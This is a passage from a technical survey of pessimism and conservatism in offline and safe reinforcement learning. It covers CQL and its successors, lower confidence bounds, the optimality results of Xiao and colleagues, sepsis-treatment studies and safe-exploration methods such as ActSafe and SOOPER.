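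### How CQL has fared since 2020

Kumar and colleagues tested CQL on D4RL, a collection of recorded data for simulated robots, on which random behaviour scores about 0 and an expert about 100. CQL did about as well as the best earlier methods when the data came from a single policy, and improved on them most when the data came from a mixture of policies. It scored 110.5 on combined records from a random and an expert Hopper agent, where no other method scored above 11.1, and 15.8 and 14.9 in two large mazes, where all the others scored 0. On the Atari game Q*bert, with only 1 percent of the recorded data, it scored 14,012, against 384 for the next best method. With 10 percent of the data, though, it came second in Seaquest and Asterix.

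They also compared predicted values with the discounted rewards the policies then collected. On one set of Hopper data, CQL's predictions were about 43 too low. Taking the minimum of several networks' estimates doesn't remove errors that all the networks share. With two networks, as in TD3, the predictions were 3.7 million too high, and with twenty they were still about 24,000 too high.

By 2026, CQL was a baseline for newer methods. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compare it with some of these and with their own successor to it, CPQL. The averages below are calculated from the totals they report.

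| Method | Walking and running (15 tasks) | Robot hand (8 tasks) | Mazes (6 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 49.6 | 11.7 | 20.0 |
| CQL | 67.3 | 11.7 | 50.6 |
| IQL, which never evaluates unrecorded actions | 68.9 | 14.8 | 63.0 |
| EPQ, which penalises only where coverage is thin | 79.6 | 16.1 | 54.4 |
| CPQL | 83.5 | 20.8 | 66.3 |

All the offline methods in the table are conservative about unrecorded actions in some way. The newer ones improve on CQL mostly by using a smaller or more selective penalty. CPQL updates its estimates with rewards from several consecutive recorded steps instead of one, so they depend less on the network's predictions for unrecorded actions. A small α is therefore enough. Kim and Oh report that CQL's scores change sharply with α, while CPQL's stay fairly steady.

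Kim and Oh are testing their own method, and they concede that it may do worse on low-quality data. On the robot-hand tasks, CQL's average score is no better than imitation's, and no method in the table scores far above 20 on a scale where an expert scores 100.

### Subtracting the uncertainty

A more direct approach reverses the confidence bounds of optimistic methods. For each action, the agent takes the average recorded reward and *subtracts* a margin that shrinks as the number of records for that action grows. The result is a lower confidence bound, and the agent picks the action with the highest bound.

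Suppose an agent has a record of 100 plays of two gambling machines, 90 on one that paid 0.6 on average and 10 on one that paid 0.8. UCB1's margins for these machines are 0.32 and 0.96. An optimist adds the margins to the averages, which gives 0.92 and 1.76, and plays the second machine. A pessimist subtracts them, which gives 0.28 and −0.16, or 0 if it takes into account that rewards can't be negative. It plays the first machine because ten plays are too few to rely on the second's higher average.

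The guarantee mirrors the one for optimism. Let L(a) be the lower bound for action a, and suppose that it is never above the true average μ(a). (This μ has nothing to do with the one in CQL.) If the agent takes the action â with the highest lower bound, and a* is truly best, then

$$\mu(a^*)-\mu(\hat a)\;\le\;\mu(a^*)-L(\hat a)\;\le\;\mu(a^*)-L(a^*)$$

The agent therefore loses at most the amount by which it underrates the best action, however little it knows about the others. An optimist loses at most the amount by which it overrates the action it takes, which is a useful limit when taking the action reduces the error. Offline, the agent can't reduce any error, so the pessimist's limit is more useful, and it depends on how well the records happen to cover the best action.

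*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2021) extends this to decisions with many steps. It bounds the loss by twice the sum of the margins along the path that the best policy would take. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) sets out how much coverage different results require. The most demanding results require the records to contain every action in every state that any policy can reach. With 1,000 states and 25 actions, the rarest combination could then make up at most one record in 25,000. The least demanding results only require the records to cover the states and actions of one optimal policy. Yin and colleagues call this arguably the weakest assumption under which an agent can accurately learn the best achievable value.

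If the second lever is good, the records in the lever example don't meet even the weaker condition. That lever has no recorded pulls, so its lower bound is 0 and the agent keeps to the known one. It would do so even if the good version gave 1,000 per pull, since a pessimist ignores the best case just as an optimist ignores the worst. The guarantee still holds, but it is weak here because the agent may be underestimating the second lever's value by 10.

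Pessimism depends on margins that are wide enough. Statisticians know how to calculate these margins for tables and some simple models, but they have no reliable method for neural networks. Kumar and colleagues note that uncertainty estimates borrowed from research on exploration have generally performed poorly offline. Offline learning also has no later trials that could correct for a margin that is too narrow.

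Good margins for the recorded states may not be enough either, because a deployed agent can drift into states that the records never covered, a risk that Kumar and colleagues acknowledge for CQL. In those states, a pessimistic agent may have no tested action to fall back on.

### Unfamiliar and harmful actions

CQL's penalty depends on α, μ and π_β, none of which measures harm. The rare action in the worked example gets a penalty of 4.5 whether it would save a patient or kill one. BCQ's restriction and the margin in a lower confidence bound likewise depend on how much data there is about an action, not on how dangerous it is.

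The penalty often protects against harm because the people who produced the records tried to avoid harm. Professional cleaners don't push wet mops into outlets, so an office robot trained on their records would avoid doing so too. It would also avoid a better mop that the office has just bought if the cleaners had never used one. If the records came from a robot that acted at random, mopping the outlet would be as common in them as any other action, so the penalty wouldn't discourage it. The robot would have to learn of the danger from the recorded rewards.

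For familiar actions, only the recorded rewards protect against harm. If an action often does harm and the reward reflects this, its Q-value will be low without any added penalty. But suppose the cleaners always left the floors wet, and visitors slipped after the recording had stopped. The action is common and its recorded reward is good, so a conservative method would not discourage it, and CQL may even add a bonus to its Q-value.

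Research on sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, shows how hard it is to interpret an agent's choice when it departs from the recorded treatment. Several groups have trained agents on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, to choose doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) describes a common set-up in which the agent chooses among 25 treatments for every four-hour interval, combining five dose levels of fluids with five of vasopressors. Researchers can't simply try a learned policy on patients, so they have to evaluate it from past records too.

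*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) compares a learned policy with what physicians did. The physicians rarely gave vasopressors except to patients with very high SOFA scores, which measure organ failure. The learned policy followed the same pattern for less severely ill patients but not for the sickest, and the paper considers scarce data the likely reason. It says that relying on the policy for the sickest patients might not be advisable.

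Other learned policies have favoured treatments that clinicians seldom used. In *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, clinicians avoided vasopressors about 85 percent of the time. *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise in optimal treatment* reports that clinicians tended towards low doses, while a policy learned from the data alone tended towards high ones. When the researchers added clinical expertise to the method, the doses for mild sepsis fell.

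*Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* found that learned agents consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death, while clinicians gave them to such patients only about 40 percent of the time. We would expect this pattern from extrapolation error, but it isn't proof. The results were similar when the researchers changed the training scheme and the algorithm, and when they had several networks vote, so a quirk of one network is an unlikely explanation. All the networks could still have learned the same error from the same records, and the results don't show that the clinicians were wrong.

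A conservative method would pull a policy that recommends rarely used high doses back towards the usual doses. That helps patients if clinicians avoid high doses because they are dangerous, but harms them if clinicians avoid a better treatment out of habit. The penalty would be the same in both cases if the dose were equally rare in the data. The penalty also wouldn't reveal a problem with a standard dose. In one of the studies reviewed in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021), the agent received a reward of 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days. If a routine treatment caused lasting disability in some survivors, the reward would not reflect that harm, and a penalty on rare actions would do little to discourage the treatment.

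## What pessimism costs, and whether theory favours it

*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined the simplest offline problem and found that pessimism has no advantage by the usual worst-case standard. Pessimism may still seem the obvious rule for offline learning, because an agent that can't make new trials learns nothing from a bold choice.

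### Choosing one option from fixed data

In their problem, an agent has a fixed record of results for k options, with at least one result for each, and must pick a single option. Its regret is the true average reward of the best option minus that of the option it picks. True averages lie between 0 and 1, and the noise in a single result can be about as large as that whole range. The agent calculates an index for each option i,

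$$\bar{x}_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

where x̄ᵢ is the average recorded reward and nᵢ the number of results, and picks the option with the highest index. If α is positive, the index is an upper confidence bound and the agent is an optimist. If α is negative, it is a lower bound and the agent is a pessimist. A greedy agent sets α to 0 and goes by the averages alone.

Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule can keep its worst-case regret below the order of 1/√n, where n is the number of results for the least-tested option. They also prove that every index rule with α in a suitable range comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit. These nearly minimax optimal rules include optimistic, greedy and pessimistic ones.

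The worst cases match for the same reason as in the lever example, where an agent loses as much reward per step by ignoring a good lever as by choosing a bad one.

The guarantee is weak when data are scarce. With two options, Xiao and colleagues' upper limit on regret falls below 1, the most that any agent could lose, only when the least-tested option has more than about 200 results. With ten options, the threshold is about 440. If an action has only one or two results, the limit is therefore above 1 and guarantees nothing for either optimists or pessimists.

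### When each rule wins

Rules with the same worst case can perform very differently on a given problem. The pessimist does well if at least one good option is well tested, even if the rest are not. The optimist does well if there is a good option and every *worse* option is well tested, so that no worse option can look better than it really is. The greedy agent needs both a good option and the options worse than it to be well tested.

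Suppose some options are good and the rest are bad. If the records cover only some of the good options, the pessimist picks one of those, while the optimist picks an unexamined bad one. If the records cover all of the bad options and none of the good ones, the pessimist picks a bad option and the optimist picks a good one. Records left by competent people usually resemble the first case.

No rule is best on every problem. Xiao and colleagues prove that for any rule, there is a problem on which another nearly minimax-optimal rule does better by a factor that grows without limit as the data grow. They use two mirror-image problems, one in which the first option is better and one in which the second is. A rule that leans towards the first option does extremely well on the first problem and worse on the second. The best compromise is a rule that leans neither way, but on each problem it does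 far worse than a rule that leans towards the better option.

This result concerns the ratio between the rules' regrets, and the regrets themselves can be tiny. With 100 observations of each option, the two options in the proof have true averages of 1 and 0. The neutral rule's regret is then less than a trillionth, though the regret of the rule that leans the right way is far smaller.

### How often pessimism comes out ahead

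Xiao and colleagues then ask which rule does better if chance determines what the records cover. They let m of the k options have unlimited data and the others one result each, and compare the upper limits on regret that they have proved for each rule. The pessimist's limit is lower in at least this share of cases:

$$1-\frac{m!\,(k-m)!}{k!}$$

If three of ten options are well tested, there are 120 possible sets of well-tested options, and the pessimist has the better limit in at least 119 of them. The exception is the set of the three worst options. With two options, one of them well tested, the pessimist is only guaranteed the better limit in one of the two possible cases.

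The figure of 119 in 120 exaggerates the pessimist's advantage because it compares limits on regret, not regret itself. The pessimist's limit depends on the best well-tested option, while the optimist's allows for it picking the worst barely tested one. In practice, the optimist does little better than choosing at random among the seven barely tested options, since one noisy result reveals little about an option's average. By symmetry, a random one of those seven is better than all three well-tested options a quarter of the time. The pessimist still does better, mainly because it can tell which of its three options is best.

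Xiao and colleagues checked the comparison with simulations. With 100 options, the pessimist did best when the records came from someone who often chose the best or tenth-best option and spread the other choices evenly. The optimist did best when the records contained hardly any results for the best option, or for the ten best. With two options, each rule did best on half of the problems. When a random half or quarter of the options were well tested, the share of problems on which the pessimist did best quickly approached 1 as the number of options grew.

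Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, offer an explanation for this. Let f(x) be the true value of option x and f̂(x) the agent's estimate, and let x* be the best option. An agent that picks the option with the highest estimate loses at most

$$\min_x\Big([f(x^*)-f(x)]+[f(x)-\hat f(x)]\Big)+\max_x\Big(\hat f(x)-f(x)\Big)$$

The minimum is small as long as there is one good option that the agent doesn't underrate by much. The maximum is small only if the agent overrates no option by much, so one large overestimate can ruin the choice. Buckman and colleagues argue that real tasks have enormously many bad policies, few good ones, and too little data on most of them. An agent that ignores its uncertainty will probably overrate several policies and choose one of them, which will probably be bad.

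This reason for pessimism applies even when little is at stake, because it depends on how common good policies are, not on how much harm bad ones do.

Xiao and colleagues also propose a standard that favours pessimism. It divides an agent's regret by how hard it would be to estimate the best option's value if one already knew which option was best. That estimate gets easier as the best option accumulates results. Suppose there are only two options, and the best is better by 0.1. It keeps accumulating results, while the other has just one. The optimist picks the worse option at least half the time, so its regret never drops below 0.05. The greedy agent picks it about 46 percent of the time. For both, regret divided by difficulty therefore grows without limit. The pessimist's ratio grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of results, which is very slow.

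The new standard is lenient where pessimism fails. If the best option has only a single result, its value is hard to estimate, so the standard allows large regret for an agent that ignores that option. Xiao and colleagues describe the result as only a characterisation of pessimism, which helps when the data are informative about the best option.

### Whether high stakes break the tie

These results treat a missed gain and a loss of the same size alike, and they assume a bounded scale. One could reply that in high-stakes choices the known option is tolerable, and the worst case is much further below it than the best case is above it. Suppose the known lever is worth 5, and the untested lever is worth 10 if good and −1,000 if bad, and pulling it can't be undone. A pessimist who stays with the known lever gives up at most 5, while an optimist who pulls the untested one risks ending up 1,005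 worse off.

This reply is compatible with Xiao and colleagues' theorem. If we rescale the values so that −1,000 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1, the known lever is at about 0.995. The theorem's worst case allows the known option to lie anywhere on the scale, including near the bottom, where a pessimist can lose almost everything by staying with it. If we know that it lies at 0.995, the pessimist can lose at most 0.005, compared with 0.995 for the optimist.

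The argument for pessimism from lopsided stakes is informal, and it assumes that the known option will remain tolerable and that the possible gain is modest. If the untested action is a treatment that might save as many people as it would kill if it failed, the gain missed by avoiding it is as large as the possible loss, and the situation resembles "Heaven or Hell".

The argument also doesn't justify ignoring probabilities. An agent that weighs both cases pulls this lever once it is more than about 99.5 percent sure that the lever is good, whereas an agent that considers only the worst case refuses even when the chance of the bad version is one in a million. Lopsided stakes are a reason to demand strong evidence before taking an untested action, but an agent that has such evidence should sometimes act.

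Such evidence can be hard to obtain. In the previous section's example, one gambling machine had 90 recorded plays and another had 10, with margins of 0.32 and 0.96 for rewards between 0 and 1. If rewards could range from −1,000 to 10, the same statistical guarantee would require margins of about 323 and 969. A pessimist would then pick the machine with 90 plays even if its average were 600 lower. With margins this wide, the pessimist largely ignores the rewards and mostly repeats the action recorded most often.

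Buckman and colleagues prove a similar result for methods that penalise a policy for departing from the recorded behaviour. In their version, the strength of the penalty runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 − γ or above the method is identical to imitation and learns nothing from the recorded rewards. For γ = 0.99, that threshold is 0.01. These methods aren't guaranteed to find the best policy even with unlimited data, whereas a penalty based on actual uncertainty would shrink as the data accumulate.

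### A fear that experience cannot correct

An agent that can run new trials may also be too pessimistic to learn from them. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows this for AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent that gives some probability to every computable environment.

They start with any policy that a program could compute, such as always pulling the known lever. They then build an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows this policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure. Their "dogmatic prior" gives this environment a probability of 1/(1 + ε) and spreads the remaining ε/(1 + ε) over all computable environments, as an ordinary prior would. With ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99 percent sure that any departure leads to a reward of 0 forever.

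On a scale where the maximum reward forever is worth 1, departing from the policy is then worth at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\approx 0.0099$$

The known lever is worth 0.5 on this scale, so the agent never pulls the other one, even if it would yield 1 every time.

More experience doesn't help. As long as the agent follows the prescribed policy, the punishing environment predicts exactly the same observations as the ordinary mixture of environments, so after a million steps the agent still gives the punishing environment a probability of 99 percent. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own actions but generally not the value of actions it doesn't take. The agent has a reason to depart only when it expects almost nothing from following the prescribed policy, so it would keep to a policy worth 0.02 even if one worth 1 were available.

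This agent weighs good and bad cases by their probability, so it isn't strictly a pessimist, but it behaves like one because its prior gives nearly all the weight to a bad case. The prior is contrived, and if departures really were fatal, the agent would be right to conform. But as long as it conforms, its experience is the same whether departures are fatal or harmless, so it can't find out which they are.

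The usual remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling. With ε = 0.01, about one in a hundred environments the agent draws would come from the ordinary mixture, and the agent might then pull the other lever. Exploring this way frees the agent from a baseless fear, but it also makes the agent take actions it considers 99 percent likely to be ruinous.

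### Assuming the worst at every step

A more extreme kind of pessimism judges an action by the worst that could follow, however unlikely. *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Heger, 1994) introduced a version of Q-learning that minimises the worst-case total cost. Suppose a robot crossing a room has a tiny chance of a fatal fall if the floor is dry and a larger chance if it is wet. The worst case is the same on both floors, so the robot would have no reason to prefer the dry one, and it would choose to stay still instead.

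Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, report that Gaskett found in 2003 that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good. They take this from García and Fernández's *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015). Gaskett's variant is milder, assuming that at each future step the agent will take the worst action with some probability and the best one otherwise.

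Suppose that probability is 1 percent, and the best action is worth 10 in each of two states. If the worst action is worth −1,000 in the first state and 0 in the second, the first state is worth −0.1 and the second 9.9. The agent therefore avoids states where a slip would be disastrous, but still moves about in states where a slip would do little harm.

Gaskett's finding is evidence against extreme pessimism, but not against lower confidence bounds in general. Under Heger's criterion, unlike with a confidence bound, the agent assumes bad luck even when it knows exactly how unlikely that is, so no amount of data makes it bolder.

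### Penalties on actions that the data cover well

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated values of actions that a policy takes more often than they appear in the records, can also be too pessimistic about familiar actions. Its penalty depends on an action's share of the records, not on how many records there are. If the policy takes an action 90 percent of the time and the action makes up 10 percent of the records for that state, the formula from the previous section gives a penalty of 8α, whether the agent has one record of the action or 100,000.

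Yeom, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Exclusively Penalized Q-learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the effect in Pendulum, a simulated task in which each action is a single number. In one case, the recorded actions at the starting state were spread evenly from −2 to 2, and the policy they evaluated chose actions close to 0. The records covered the policy's actions, so those actions needed no penalty. CQL still undervalued actions near 0 substantially and overvalued others, and the errors grew with α.

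Setting α to 0 would have removed these errors, but it would have been a mistake in another case, where the recorded actions clustered around −1 and 1 and the policy again acted near 0. The data there contained few actions like the policy's, and CQL's penalty guarded against overestimation. Yeom and colleagues' method, EPQ, therefore multiplies the penalty by a factor that stays at 1 where the policy's actions are rare in the data and shrinks where coverage exceeds a threshold. They lower the threshold when there is more data, which reduces the penalty for more actions. EPQ outscored CQL in Kim and Oh's comparison.

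In *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning*, Shimizu, Levine and colleagues (2024) instead lower the values only of actions that are far from any recorded one, because neural networks estimate values fairly well between known points but poorly far beyond them. They prove that, in a simplified setting, their method is less pessimistic than CQL about a state's value without overestimating it. They also report better results than leading methods on simulated robots.

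Selective penalties bring back part of the risk that the original penalty removed. Shimizu and colleagues prove that their method overrates individual actions by at most a small amount, but the proof assumes that the network's errors are small for actions close to the data. That is reasonable for a robot's joint, where slightly more force usually has a slightly larger effect, but less reasonable where a small change in the action can have a drastically different effect. If a drug becomes toxic just above the highest recorded dose, the toxic dose is close to the data and may not be penalised.

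### When the familiar course is the dangerous one

A pessimist stays with what it knows, and that protects it only if what it knows is acceptable. Suppose again that the untested action is worth 10 if good and −1,000 if bad. If the known course is worth K, trying the untested action is better on average when the probability of the good version exceeds

$$\frac{K+1{,}000}{1{,}010}$$

| Value of the known course | Most a pessimist can lose by staying | Most an optimist can lose by trying | Chance of the good version needed |
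|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1,005 | 99.5% |
| −495 | 505 | 505 | 50% |
| −900 | 910 | 100 | 9.9% |
| −990 | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% |

An agent that looks only at the worst case stays with the known course in every row, because −990 is better than −1,000. In the last row, it turns down a chance of escape to avoid making a near-certain disaster slightly worse. The argument from lopsided stakes favours the untested action there, because the known course is already close to the bottom of the scale.

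In medicine, for example, if a patient will almost certainly die under the usual treatment, a drug that nobody has tried on such a patient can hardly make the outcome worse. Conservative methods would still penalize the drug because it is rare in the records. A high enough estimate of the drug's value could outweigh the penalty, but for a drug with no records that estimate would be a guess.

The harm in a familiar course of action may also be hard to see. A self-driving car may have kept a steady speed for thousands of miles with good results when a lorry stops across the road ahead. The car may never have braked as hard as possible, but keeping its speed is also untested in this situation. A method that treats this as ordinary driving would count the fatal action as familiar, while one that distinguishes the two situations would count every action as untested, including doing nothing.

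Worst-case reasoning then gives no guidance, because every action has the same worst case. Cohen and Hutter allow for this by having their pessimistic agent leave the choice to a mentor when even its best policy has a worst-case value of zero, the lowest possible.

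## Exploring with optimism about reward and pessimism about harm

An agent that combines reward and harm in a single number has to be optimistic about both or pessimistic about both. A constrained Markov decision process separates them into a reward, which the agent tries to maximise, and a cost, which measures harm and has to stay within a limit. The agent can then be optimistic about reward and pessimistic about harm. It follows the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of reward among those whose pessimistic estimate of harm is within the limit.

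Suppose the office robot can mop at six speeds. Harm is the probability of an accident per run, and the limit is 0.1. The robot has used speed 1 often enough to be confident that its accident probability is at most 0.05, and the designer has told it that each step up in speed adds at most 0.05. Speed 6 is five steps up, so its accident probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.3. It appears to offer the most reward, but the robot can't use it because 0.3 is above the limit.

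Because the robot may not yet try speed 6, it has to narrow this interval by learning from similar actions. It may start with speed 2, where the upper bound on the probability of an accident is 0.1, the highest the limit allows. After 59 runs at speed 2 without an accident, the robot can be 95 percent confident that the probability at that speed is below 0.05, which lowers the upper bound for speed 3 to 0.1. If it then completes 59 accident-free runs at each of speeds 3, 4 and 5, the interval for speed 6 narrows to between 0 and 0.1, so the robot may try speed 6 after 236 runs in total. If the true probability at speed 4 is 0.08, the runs there will almost certainly include an accident, and the robot will not move on to speed 5 on that evidence. An agent that subtracted harm from reward and was optimistic about the total would have assumed no harm and started at speed 6.

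### Getting home again

An early version of this idea does without a list of harms. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel treat exploration as safe if the agent can probably still get home. Suppose the agent follows an exploring policy π_o until someone recalls it at a random time T, and then switches to a return policy π_r. The exploring policy is δ-safe if

$$\max_{\pi_r}\;\Pr\big(\text{the agent gets home}\mid \pi_o\text{ until }T,\text{ then }\pi_r\big)\;\ge\;\delta$$

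The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about its environment. A robot helicopter with δ = 0.98 has at least a 98 percent chance of landing safely when its operator ends the flight. The agent can use any exploration bonus as long as it chooses among δ-safe policies.

The return policy can't depend on knowledge the agent lacks. Suppose there is certainly a way back, but it is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the wrong choice can't be undone. A return policy exists in either case, but the agent has only a 50% chance of choosing it.

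The agent also cannot plan with its average model of the environment. Suppose a button opens the only door home, and it is equally likely to work every time or never. In the average model, each press has an independent 50 percent chance of working, so ten presses open the door with a probability of 99.9 percent. But if the first press fails, the other nine will too, so the actual chance of getting home is 50 percent.

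Moldovan and Abbeel also argue that safety is a property of policies, not of single states or actions. In their example, a safe policy and a policy that ends in a trap begin with the same action, so whether that action is safe depends on what the agent does next. Repetition matters too, since an action with a 1 percent chance of stranding the agent may be acceptable once but not a hundred times.

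Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. The proof constructs an environment where the way home can be open only if some assignment of true and false satisfies a given logical formula, and finding out whether such an assignment exists is a standard hard problem. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. It starts from the average model and subtracts a penalty for uncertain moves. Every policy that meets this condition is δ-safe, but the condition also rules out some δ-safe policies. In one test, a move had a 20 percent chance of leaving the agent with no way back, and the method overestimated this risk by a factor of two.

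They tested the method on grids of squares with random heights from 1 to 5. The agent could drop down any cliff but climb only one level at a time, and it saw only the neighbouring squares. A version of R-MAX, adapted to seek moves that would reveal unknown squares, went down greedily and got stuck before it had seen the whole map. The safe explorer at first avoided one move because it had found no way back, then made the move after seeing more of the terrain. On randomly generated grids, the safety constraint increased the share of squares the agent explored.

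A second experiment simulated a rover for 15,000 steps on a real 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. The table shows how much the rover learned, measured by the reduction in the entropy of its height map.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
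| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover without a safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that required a 98 percent chance of return but calculated that chance from the average model did just as badly. Requiring a guaranteed return made exploration impossible.

In terrain with traps, caution can help an agent learn more, because a stranded agent stops learning. The results don't show how cautious an agent should be, because they come from one map and the measure counts only knowledge. It therefore favours the setting of 0.70, even though few owners of a real rover would accept a 30 percent chance of losing it.

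### Capping actions that lead to dead ends

*Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) defines a dead end as a state from which every course of action eventually ends badly, though the agent may continue for some time first. When dead ends are common and rewards are far away, ordinary exploration can take prohibitively long. The paper proposes secure exploration, which caps the probability of taking each action and lowers the cap for actions more likely to lead to a dead end.

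*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) generalises the rule. If an action leads to a dead end or an immediate bad ending with probability λ or more, the agent may choose it with probability at most 1 − λ. For example, if an action is fatal 80 percent of the time, the agent may choose it with a probability of at most 20 percent.

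To apply the rule, the agent learns a second set of Q-values, Q_D, from a reward of −1 for a bad ending and 0 for everything else, without discounting. If these values are accurate, −Q_D(s,a) is the lowest probability of a bad ending that the agent can achieve after taking action a in state s. The cap is then

$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\le\;1+Q_D(s,a)$$

The cap rules out an action only if it is certain to end badly. If an action is fatal half the time, the agent may still take it half the time, which gives it a 25 percent chance of dying on each visit to that state. That may be acceptable in Montezuma's Revenge, one of the 2019 test environments, but not where death is permanent.

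For an untested action, the cap depends on Q_D's initial value. If a table initializes Q_D to 0, the cap is 1 and has no effect until the agent has experienced some harm. If it initializes Q_D to −1, the cap is 0, so the agent never takes the action and never corrects the value. Fatemi and colleagues point out that overestimation tends to raise Q_D, so the method misses more dangerous treatments but gives fewer false alarms.

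They applied the method offline to records of patients with sepsis. They estimated that 12 percent of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced the chances of survival, some as early as 24 hours before death.

### Expanding what the agent knows to be safe

More recent methods learn a model of the environment with margins of error and use the margins for both optimism about reward and pessimism about harm. In *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), the agent considers every model that fits its data. A policy counts as safe if its expected cost stays within the budget even under the worst of these models.

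Exploration has two stages. In the first, the agent ignores reward and picks the safe policy that should take it where its model is most uncertain. The new data narrow the margins, which lowers the estimated worst-case harm of similar policies and allows some of them into the safe set. In the second, the agent maximises reward within the enlarged set. The first stage is necessary because the best policy may lie outside the initial set, and an agent that pursued only reward might never collect the data needed to admit it.

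Under assumptions about the environment, the algorithm keeps the expected cost within the budget in every episode with high probability. It also finds a policy that is nearly optimal among those it can reach by safe expansion, but it may miss a better policy that safe expansion can't reach.

In two small tasks, balancing a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, ActSafe incurred no penalties for unsafe behaviour during learning. A version without pessimism and an existing algorithm that explores without regard to safety both did, but ActSafe ended up with less reward than either. In harder tasks, where the agent saw only images, ActSafe had far fewer violations than the methods it was compared with, but the agent first collected data for 200,000 steps in which unsafe behaviour was not penalised. As and colleagues consider this realistic, since engineers can often collect initial data under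 supervision.

SOOPER, which Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, drops the separate stage without reward. It starts with a cautious policy, learned from a simulator or recorded data, that can take over at any time. Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy. It goes ahead only if

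$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,Q_c(s_t,a_t)<d$$

where c_{<t} is the discounted cost before step t, Q_c is the pessimistic estimate and d is the budget. Suppose the budget is 5 and the agent has used 3. If the second term is 1.5, the total is 4.5 and the agent takes the action. If the term is 2.5, the total is 5.5 and the cautious policy takes over.

The agent plans its exploration in simulated runs of its learned model. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to the reward, while Q_c includes a penalty for the same uncertainty. A simulated run stops wherever the cautious policy would take over, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that policy would earn from there. The agent therefore looks for routes that earn more than the cautious policy without triggering the switch to it.

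Wendl and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the agent stays within its expected-cost budget throughout learning, and its regret relative to the best policy that respects the budget grows more slowly than the number of episodes. In five simulated tasks where the cautious policy came from an inaccurate simulator, SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout and got at least about as much reward as any other tested method that did so. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres, it ended up with roughly twice the reward of its starting policy, again without exceeding the budget.

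These results are strong, but they concern expected cost, and a policy with a low expected cost can still occasionally go badly wrong. The theory also assumes that someone resets the agent after each episode. Wendl and colleagues name guarantees about particular dangerous states and learning without resets as problems they have yet to solve. Both are essential if a single mistake can't be undone.

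### Too cautious to find the safe path

Pessimism about harm can also prevent an agent from finding a safe solution. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) show this in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, using a maze with two paths to the goal. The short path costs 20 in the 15 percent of episodes when a guard is there, and 2 otherwise. The long path always costs 4, and the limit is 5. The short path's average cost is within the limit at 4.7 (0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 20), so an agent that considers only averages takes it. An agent that must stay within the limit even in the worst 5 percent of episodes should take the long path.

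WCSAC, an established algorithm for such risk-averse learning, found the long path in only 60 percent of its training runs, and in only 30 percent when the guard appeared in 10 percent of episodes. In the other runs it got stuck on a poor policy. McCarthy and colleagues think WCSAC overestimated the danger of the long path and so explored too little to discover that it was safe. Their algorithm, ORAC, succeeded in 100 and 80 percent of runs, respectively. With only ten runs per setting, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between the algorithms is large.

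ORAC, however, is optimistic about harm as well as reward. While exploring, it uses an upper confidence bound for reward and a lower one for cost. Its only caution is that it estimates cost as the average over the worst outcomes. Optimism about cost helps it stop avoiding actions that are actually safe, but can also lead it into real harm, and McCarthy and colleagues say that it does not guarantee safe exploration. They aim for a policy that is safe after training, which makes the method suitable for simulators.

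A method can be less cautious without being optimistic about harm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) examines an earlier algorithm that evaluates a state by what would happen if the agent continued its ordinary task. That algorithm treats some little-explored states as dead ends even though the agent could still escape them. The paper proposes evaluating each state by the best available escape instead, and proves that this gives the agent more room to explore with no loss of safety.

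*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) addresses over-caution in safety critics, the networks that estimate future cost. Conservative critics raise these estimates to avoid missing dangers. If this makes everything look similarly dangerous, the agent can't tell which change in its behaviour would make it safer, and learning stalls. Their method raises estimates mainly for actions whose cost is uncertain, and doubles the increase where the predicted cost is above average.

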